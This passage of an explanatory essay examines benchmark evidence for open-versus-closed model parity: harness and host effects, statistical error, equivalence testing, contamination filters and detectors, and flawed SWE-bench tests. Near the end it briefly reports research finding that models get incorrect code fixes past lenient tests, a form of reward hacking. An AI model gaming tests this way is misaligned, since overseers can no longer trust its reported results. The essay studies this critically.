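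Arena data may be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of an SFT mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much among human voters.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The possible biases could distort parity claims in either direction. Private testing could have inflated the scores of Meta's open-weight models, while greater access to data could have helped closed models stay ahead.

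### Claims about one domain

A company that needs contract reviews may care little about competition maths, and a small open model trained for one job might beat a larger general model at that job. Noeri made this kind of claim on November 23, 2026. Noeri takes an open-weight model and improves the data, the harness and the model itself for a particular use. The table gives Noeri's own figures, using each system's best result across the settings shown.

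| Benchmark | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% | 55.4% | 40.2% |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8% | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
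| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0% | 70.3% | 81.4% |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9% | 79.9% | 73.5% |

Noeri's system clearly leads in finance and law, where its 10.6-point advantage on PRBench is more than six times the standard error of the gap. But on the last three tests, the better of the two closed models ties with Noeri's system or narrowly beats it. The drug-discovery scores have standard errors of five to six points, so they can't establish either a lead or parity. Noeri chose these two closed models because it believes most teams use them, so they may not be the strongest available.

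DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open base model, scored 48.7% on PRBench before specialisation, and Noeri's process added 17.3 points. We can't tell how much of that gain came from post-training, because the process also changes the harness. The cost per task rose from about 2 cents to 13 cents, compared with 52 cents for Opus 5.5 at its highest-scoring setting.

Noeri says the gains hold on tasks its systems had never seen. If those tasks came from the same benchmarks, they could still share a format and grading style that the process had adapted to. The comparison is useful for a buyer choosing between Noeri's product and an ordinary Claude subscription. To show that the open model itself is better for the job, someone would have to build a finance and law harness for Opus 5.5 with the same effort.

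The PRBench results also include Kimi K3.1 Pro without specialisation. In Moonshot's own tests, the model had performed about as well as Opus 5.5, but on Noeri's finance and law test it scored 46.6% at best, 8.8 points behind Opus 5.5.

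## Why the same model gets different scores

Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. Chang and colleagues found this when they looked for published results to compare with Rufus-Air's. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B scores 92.9 on AIME 25 according to Red Hat AI, 90.4 according to NVIDIA and 89.5 according to Li Auto, a difference of about one problem in 30 between the highest and lowest. GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.3 on Multi-challenge in NVIDIA's report but 45.3 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The owner changed the judge and 54 of the questions in February 2026, which may explain some of the 13-point difference.

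Other benchmarks change under the same or nearly the same name. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Mistral reported 63.6 on LiveCodeBench for its Small 4 model without saying which months' problems it used, while another company reported 57.9 on problems from February to May 2025. The Amazon team used the second figure because its dates fit. It also guessed that the lower number in an entry of "88.3 (96.7)", in a row marked as using tools, was the score without them.

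Because of such gaps, the team treats other groups' scores only as reference points. On the Hard Prompt part of Arena-Hard v2, for example, its results table lists 90.3 for GPT-OSS-120B and 89.1 for Rufus-Air. The first figure comes from NVIDIA, which named neither the judge nor the opponent, so readers can't tell which model did better. Scores can differ even when they come from the same team, as with the finished Rufus-Air, which scores 76.9 on IFBench in the main results and 80.7 in the evaluations from its last training stage.

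### Simulated customers and judges

In Tau2-Bench, the model under test serves a customer played by another language model. Chang and colleagues tested four models with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer, keeping the tasks, tools and judge the same. The table gives the retail scores. The Rufus-Air version they tested slightly predates the finished one.

| Customer | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Super |
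|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 86.4 |

When the model playing the customer changed from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points, while INTELLECT-3 gained only 7.3. As a result, INTELLECT-3 went from leading GLM-4.5-Air by 11.4 points to trailing it by 5.0. A fair comparison therefore requires the same customer for both models, but a different customer might still change the ranking. In the telecom tasks, however, all four models kept their order.

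Published Tau2 scores rarely meet even the first condition. Artificial Analysis uses a Qwen3 model as the customer, while NVIDIA and Solar Open's developer don't name theirs in their reports. Qwen3.5's published retail score is 22.7 points below the finished Rufus-Air's, but a different customer model could produce that gap by itself.

The choice of LLM judge can also favour one model. For its AA-Briefcase test of office work, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among three judges to reduce bias towards models from the judges' own families. The same judge grades a given checklist item for every model. But the three judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each scores its own family's style slightly higher, those companies' closed models all gain an advantage over an open model with no judge from its family. A tester could check for this by having an open model regrade a sample.

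### Memory, harness and reasoning effort

A long web search can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, so the harness has to select what the model keeps. Chang and colleagues compared 12 ways of doing this. The best was a scratchpad in which the agent records its findings and open questions after each round. Without it, the same model scored 10.7 points lower on BrowseComp, a larger difference than the 3.0 points added by the whole search-training stage.

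DeepSeek and Moonshot have reported BrowseComp scores with a method that clears the history when the context is full and starts again from the original question. This gives the model several attempts within one budget. The Amazon team regards this as using more computing at test time, and allowed only a single continuous attempt to measure search skill on its own. Both are reasonable things to measure, but the scores aren't comparable.

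Closed models' scores also depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
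|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the adapted one, so a tester can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. The 99.9% run in the adapted harness cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run in the standard one about $26,000, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the higher score. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in an adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

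In July 2026, OpenAI complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. That harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

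OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its products use. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it compares all models through the same minimal interface, and now publishes both results. OpenAI benefits from its preferred settings, but its argument also applies to open models, since Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 becomes unstable when a harness discards the model's earlier thinking. The safest way to support a parity claim is to report both models' scores in a common harness, and then each model's score in its own best harness.

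The worst choice is to compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% became the headline figure at its launch. Comparing that figure with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the standard harness would suggest a 92-point improvement between models, but the improvement within the standard harness was 55 points.

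### Differences between hosts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same weights. Some quantise the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. Others cap the length of answers, or use different code to read the model's tool calls. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the effects by running the official weights itself and comparing each company's service with that reference.

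GPT-OSS-120B scored 22% on a tool-calling test when run through some services, compared with 37% for the reference. GLM-5.2 scored half the reference score or less on questions from Humanity's Last Exam when run through the services with the tightest output limits, because they cut the model off while it was still reasoning. The problem varies by model, since most services for DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the reference.

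An earlier Artificial Analysis chart, which Willison discussed in August 2025, compared GPT-OSS-120B's AIME 25 scores across hosts. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and a heavily compressed version scored 36.7%. Chance could account for some of Azure's shortfall, which is only four problems, but the compressed version's shortfall is too large to be chance.

Moonshot AI found similar differences among hosts of its Kimi K2 models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether its calls are in a valid format. In November 2025, six hosts or serving programs produced valid calls only 72 to 76% of the time with the September version of K2, compared with 100% on Moonshot's service. At 72%, an agent that couldn't retry would make ten valid calls in a row less than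 4% of the time, if errors were independent.

The two checks catch different faults. One host, Groq, produced only valid calls but often made them in different cases from the official service, with a similarity score of 69.5%. Repeated runs of Moonshot's official service averaged about 84% similarity to each other, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80%.

Some of the differences came from help that Moonshot's service gives the model, such as automatically renaming the labels on earlier tool calls to the form K2 expects. Moonshot advised other hosts to do the same and to use software that prevents the model from writing an invalid call. The files that come with the weights can also affect scores. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using K2 with chat templates from after a particular update. A parity claim based on the developer's own service may therefore not hold for someone who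 downloads the weights and runs them with default software.

Moonshot traced many of the odd benchmark results for a later model to wrong sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It then fixed those settings on its own service and released a broader set of checks for other hosts. One check uses AIME 25 because its long answers expose errors from quantisation that short tests miss. Moonshot has a commercial interest in presenting its service as the standard, but anyone with the weights can run most of these checks.

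Outsiders can't run such a reference for a closed model. They depend on the developer's service or a partner's, and the developer may update the model, change its default settings or retire the version. Outsiders can't repeat a comparison with a retired version. The same problem affects tests that use closed models as judges or simulated customers. If Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 5, the Amazon team's Tau2 results would no longer be repeatable, even though Rufus-Air's base model is public. A tester should save the full outputs and record the exact model version, settings and date.

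### The standard error of a score

Even with every setting fixed, a score is only an estimate, because a benchmark contains a limited sample of the tasks it could have included. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose an open model solves 74% of 500 tasks and a closed model solves 79%. Their standard errors are about 1.96 and 1.82 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

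$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{1.96^2+1.82^2}\approx 2.68$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.2 points, either way, so the closed model's lead is somewhere between −0.2 and 10.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the lead isn't statistically significant at the usual level, and the open model's developer might announce no significant difference. But the interval also includes a lead of 10 points, which most users would notice, so the test is too small to show whether the closed model is meaningfully better.

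The formula underestimates the standard error when results aren't independent. Suppose a tester makes 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks and counts them as 1,600 independent results. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the repeats add no information, and the true standard error is four times the calculated one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), a program that applies these formulas, clustered errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

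### Testing for parity

Failing to find a difference between two models isn't enough to confirm parity, because a test with fewer tasks is more likely to miss a real difference. On a 30-problem test, a model that solves 27 and one that solves 21 are barely distinguishable by the formula above.

Artificial Analysis comes close to this mistake when it compares hosts. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* counts a host as matching the reference when the 95% interval for the host's relative score includes 100%. A host with noisier results has a wider interval, so it can pass more easily. Artificial Analysis limits this problem by repeating its tests, and it raised the repeats on its 25-question long-document test from 10 to 25.

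An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes the equivalence margin, m, and then assumes that the gap between the models is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. If d is the open model's score minus the closed model's, the usual method consists of two one-sided tests:

$$\frac{d+m}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}}>1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d-m}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}}<-1.645$$

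Passing the first test rules out, at the 5% level, that the open model is worse by m or more, and passing the second rules out that it is better by m or more. Parity requires passing both, which is the same as the whole 90% interval for the difference lying between −m and m. A developer claiming only that its model is about as good or better needs just the first test.

In the example, d is −5. With a margin of 3 points, the first calculation gives −2/2.68, or −0.75, far short of 1.645. The second gives −8/2.68, or −2.99, which passes. The data rule out a clear win for the open model but not a clear loss, so they don't support parity.

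With that margin, the test could not have confirmed parity even if the two scores had been identical, because the 90% interval extends 4.4 points either way, which is more than the margin. If both models truly solved 76.5% of tasks, a tester would need about 3,400 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming parity within 3 points.

The margin for parity has to be set before the results are known, because anyone who has seen them can pick a margin that gives the answer they want. It should depend on how much harm errors would do. A three-point difference may be trivial for drafting emails, but a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% could be unacceptable for a model that moves money between accounts.

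### Comparing results task by task

The calculation above treats the two models' results as unrelated, although both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are too hard for both, and these say little about which model is better. A paired comparison uses this information. Suppose the 500 results break down as follows:

| | Closed model solves it | Closed model fails |
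|---|---|---|
| Open model solves it | 355 | 15 |
| Open model fails | 40 | 90 |

The scores are still 74% and 79%, but the models disagree on only 55 tasks. If b is the number only the open model solved and c the number only the closed model solved, then

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)}$$

The standard error falls from 2.68 points to 1.47, a reduction that would otherwise take more than three times as many tasks. The 95% interval for the closed model's lead becomes 2.1 to 7.9 points, so the lead is now significant and a 10-point gap is excluded. The test for parity within 3 points still fails, because the 90% interval runs from 2.6 to 7.4 and so extends above 3. Since that interval also starts just below 3, the tester can say that the closed model is better but not that its lead exceeds 3 points.

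Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed to confirm parity. If equally good models disagreed on 11% of tasks, about 1,050 tasks would be enough instead of 3,400. But pairing requires each model's result on every task, so others can't make this comparison if a developer publishes only its own model's average.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paired comparisons and equivalence limits chosen in advance, and also compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between those samples is noise, because the model hasn't changed. Someone testing for parity could run the same check on the closed model. If the difference between its two samples exceeded the equivalence limits, the test would be too noisy to judge the open model.

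### Small tests and repeated attempts

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so developers usually average several attempts at each. This reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from having only 30 problems. If σ_q² is the variance in success rate between problems, σ_a² the average variance between attempts at the same problem, and k the number of attempts, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2/k}{n}}$$

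A model that always solves 24 of the 30 problems and solves the other six half the time would average 90%. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of its score would be 5.5 points. Eight attempts per problem would reduce it to 3.9 points, and 32 would reduce it to 3.7. More attempts could not bring it below about 3.65, so estimating the model's skill more precisely requires more problems.

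The Amazon team's two identical AIME 25 runs differed by 4.6 points, even though each score was an average over eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, a gap that large would occur less than one time in ten, even assuming the problems produced as much random variation as possible. The gap may have been due to chance, or something in the setup may have varied without the team noticing.

Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks, usually 16 times each for GPQA Diamond and its practice version of AIME, and publishes standard errors. It finds that others often don't report their prompt and sampling temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. These omissions make it hard to explain why their scores differ from Epoch AI's.

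### Gains that shrank on retesting

In 2025, many research groups announced that reinforcement learning had improved small reasoning models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested those models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They first measured how much the conditions affected scores, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, moved single-run scores on AIME 24 by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points.

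Running one model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. Switching from one evaluation program to another made no difference for one model but lowered another's score from 22.2 to 17.7. Models also scored lower when a short token limit cut off their reasoning or when the tester left out the chat template.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested the trained models ten times each on AIME. The table shows scores for some of the models built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs.

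| Model | AIME 24 | AIME 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but the researchers who retested the models found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had made robust gains. Models such as FastCuRL gained less on AIME 25 than on the older test, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to the older one.

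That verdict may slightly underrate FastCuRL. The ± figures show how much single runs vary, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. FastCuRL's gains of 7.6 and 4.7 points therefore each have a standard error of about 2, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain them. But each test has only 30 problems, and the gains might not appear on other problems.

Reinforcement learning still clearly helped in the retest when it started from base models. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 on 500 MATH problems, though Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 82.9. SFT on reasoning traces also worked well. OpenThinker scored 26.0 on AIME 25, while the Qwen model it started from scored 7.3. All these models are far smaller than the ones in current parity claims, and the reinforcement learning recipes date from early 2025.

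Scores also vary because the same training recipe produces a somewhat different model each time, which retesting a finished model can't reveal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings, changing only the seed for the starting values and the data order. Scores varied about twice as much between runs as the usual error bar would suggest.

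*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs a claimed gain requires. In its experiments, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Confirming a 5-point gain would take 16 runs, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures fit the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

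$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here n is the number of runs for each of the two recipes being compared. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so almost no one who trains large models can do enough runs to detect small improvements.

Some pipelines vary less between runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent, whose results agreed to within about 2 points. This agreement makes the agent's gain of about 5 points over SFT alone more credible than a single run would, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

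Training noise matters much more for claims about recipes than for claims about models. Anyone who downloads Rufus-Air's weights, if Amazon releases them, would get one particular model, so variation between training runs wouldn't affect what they get. A team that follows the recipe would train a new model. If Rufus-Air's stages vary by about 2 points between runs, as the OpenThoughts pipeline does, that team can expect most of the 14-point gain on IFBench from instruction-following training, but may not get the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified from the coding-agent stage.

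## Test questions in training data and tuning to benchmarks

Some training and testing practices only push scores up, unlike random error, which can also lower them. The best known is contamination, in which test questions or close variants appear in the training data. Discussions of contamination often conflate four things that have different effects and need different checks.

A test question might ask for the chance of drawing two red marbles from a bag of 5 red and 7 blue ones. In verbatim leakage, the training data contain this question word for word, often with its answer, 5/33. In paraphrased leakage, they contain the same problem in other words, perhaps about picking two girls from a class of 5 girls and 7 boys. A developer might instead train the model on thousands of generated problems about drawing objects from bags, each with different numbers. The model then can't recall the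 answer, but it has had far more practice at this kind of question than at probability in general. A developer can also save many versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, test each one on the benchmark and release the highest scorer. This raises the score even if the training data contain no test questions.

Training on similar tasks probably raised Rufus-Air's Tau2 scores, and checkpoint choice probably raised its LiveCodeBench score. The training teaches a real skill, though a narrower one than the test's name suggests. Choosing a checkpoint inflates the score without adding any skill, much as picking the best of several private versions does on Chatbot Arena. If the scores of ten equally good checkpoints vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average.

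### How Rufus-Air's filters work

Decontamination means searching the training data for test questions and removing the matches. Chang and colleagues first used a phrase search on the SFT data:

1. From each test question, the software takes about 20 evenly spaced phrases of eight consecutive words, known as 8-grams.
2. It joins all the messages in a training example, including tool results, converts them to lower case and looks for each phrase.
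3. If at least half of the phrases from any one question appear, it drops the example.

This screen covered ten benchmarks and removed 3,529 examples. Of these, 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from a single synthetic dataset of terminal tasks. Another 130 matched IFBench, 57 matched a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 21 matched IFEval. The team inspected unusually high match counts by hand and kept 11,874 examples that had matched SWE-bench Verified, because the shared text was generic testing code from one task.

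Maths and science questions leak most easily, so the team ran two further checks for AIME, GPQA Diamond and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. One searched for every 8-word phrase in each problem instead of a sample of phrases. It found 26 pairs in which a training example matched a test problem, 25 of them from AIME 24.

The other check used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

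$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The team read every training example with a high similarity to a test problem and confirmed 42 more pairs, for a total of 68. Most were AIME 24 problems, copied exactly or lightly reformatted. To be safe, the team removed the borderline cases too, 658 examples in all. The two rounds together removed 4,187 examples, fewer than one in 2,000.

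### What the filters miss

A 40-word question contains 33 overlapping eight-word phrases. Changing one word can alter eight of them, so changing three well-spaced words leaves only 9 intact, below the 50% threshold. Even reformatting can make a phrase search miss a copy. The exhaustive version of the search found only 26 of the 68 confirmed pairs, although most were nearly exact copies.

The team used embeddings only for maths and science, so a reworded IFBench or Tau2 question would probably have got through. The team also doesn't list LiveCodeBench or BrowseComp among the benchmarks for the SFT screen, although it reports scores on both. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters can't rule out all leakage, including in the reinforcement learning prompts, which went through the same pipeline.

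The filters also can't remove anything GLM-4.5-Air-Base had learned before Amazon downloaded it. The AIME scores are a partial check on this, because the base model dates from 2025 and its training data can't include the 2026 problems. Rufus-Air scores 88.3 on AIME 25 and 86.7 on AIME 26, a difference of about half a problem. Unless the 2026 problems were much easier, questions memorised from the base model's data can't have added much to the AIME 25 score.

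### Gains from random rewards

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format. The same kinds of reward often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

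Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones and so keeps the updates from cancelling out. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in computer code, which helped even though it couldn't run the code. Random and other spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

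A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

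Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. The missing text usually contains information needed for the solution, so Qwen could hardly have done this unless the full problems were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and repeated the training. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, made small, unstable gains at best with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 arose because the chat template had lowered the starting score, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of Qwen.

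These experiments establish that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. They are less conclusive about why random rewards worked, because long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accepts the contamination explanation and looks for the internal mechanism that makes a model switch to memorised answers.

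Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, so contamination of Qwen can't fully explain the effect. They also calculated that clipping makes a model more confident but gives it no useful signal about what to learn. In their account, random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. However, they relied mainly on MATH-500, and they cite another group's experiments, in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

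In the newest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems, which can't have leaked, and trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Because both learned from the same answers, the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that training with random rewards can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

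Their most striking results need more caution. With a different set of answers, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run by its test score uses information about correct answers that random rewards leave out. The later checkpoint had also just entered a stage of training on selected high-quality data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the school maths set GSM8K among that stage's data, and Mao and colleagues' synthetic problems seem to follow the same style. The gains may therefore depend partly on earlier practice with similar tasks, even if no questions leaked.

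Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training doesn't show that the recipe's reward caused the gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones. That difference is a better estimate of what the correct feedback contributed than the full 29.1-point gain. Developers can run the same random-reward control, ideally with a second base model and a test newer than both models.

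Comparing models built on the same base also helps control for test questions in the base model's training data. Rufus-Air and the official GLM-4.5-Air share a base model, so any test questions in its data are common to both, although one recipe may draw out memorised answers better than the other. A comparison with a closed model lacks this control because the two base models may have been trained on different test questions.

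### Detecting contamination from outside

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions, but they can write new questthat match an old test in style and difficulty. In 2024, Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems modelled on GSM8K. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, which suggests they had learned the old ones, while leading models' scores dropped little. The method is expensive, and the new questions can also leak once they are public, which is one reason some government evaluators keep their tests private.

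An easier way to avoid test questions that were in the training data is to use questions published after the model's training ended, as with AIME 25 and Qwen2.5, but a new test may be harder or easier than the old one. For a post-trained model, the questions need to be newer than its latest training data, which can be much more recent than the base model's.

A third approach, membership inference, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Most detectors rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they have seen. Min-K%, for example, looks at the least likely tokens in a passage, because a passage with no surprising tokens is probably familiar. The usual measure of a detector's quality is its AUC:

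$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(S(\text{trained on})>S(\text{not trained on})\big)$$

S is the detector's familiarity score, and the formula compares a random text from the training data with a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 13 detectors on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They post-trained it on about 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts, so they knew exactly what it had been trained on. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.558. On general questions it reached 0.758 after SFT, but 0.544 after preference training and 0.491 after reinforcement learning. Detection probably worked better after SFT because SFT trains the model to reproduce particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

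Detection also got harder as the training set grew. One detector's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 examples to 0.517 with a million. Success on a small fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a mixture of nine million examples like Rufus-Air's.

Shi and colleagues found somewhat better results on OLMo 2, with a best average AUC of 0.68. The best of their 15 unsupervised detectors was one of the simplest. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data just because it is predictable. Detectors that learned from labelled examples did no better.

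Their most useful finding is that the more effective detectors worked better on problems from purpose-built maths datasets such as GSM8K, with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on other data. This is encouraging, because leaked test questions often look like such problems. But WildTrace's best AUC on maths after SFT was only about 0.60, perhaps because its training mixture was much broader.

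An auditor can test for contamination across a whole set of questions without identifying each leaked one. Comparing 250 test questions with 250 new ones gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.026, so an average AUC of 0.558 would be just distinguishable from chance. But the result can be misleading if the two sets are poorly matched. When Zhang and colleagues compared unseen maths problems with unseen general questions, a detector reached an AUC of 0.949, which an auditor could easily have taken as proof of contamination, although the model had trained on neither set.

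Most of these detectors also need the probability of every token. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but closed services often don't provide them. Outside auditors may therefore find contamination in the open model and miss it in the closed one.

### Flaws in SWE-bench

Asking a model to recite a test requires only the model's text output, so the method also works on closed models. OpenAI used it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create and that many developers still use to compare coding agents. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's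 identification number.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. Some tests require details missing from the task description, such as a function named "get_annotation". Others check for features that aren't part of the task. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

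The flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could probably solve little more than 84%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score between 80 and 81%, close to that limit, so their similar scores are weak evidence of parity.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used repeated attempts to fool the tests and found incorrect fixes that passed for 28.5% of a sample of 49 tasks. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. With a single attempt, the share of such tasks was 18.4%, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

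Despite these problems, the Amazon team reported a SWE-bench Verified score for Rufus-Air in September. Rufus-Air's 15-point lead over the official GLM-4.5-Air is still informative because both models share a base and score well below the ceiling. The score is less useful for comparing Rufus-Air with a closed model.

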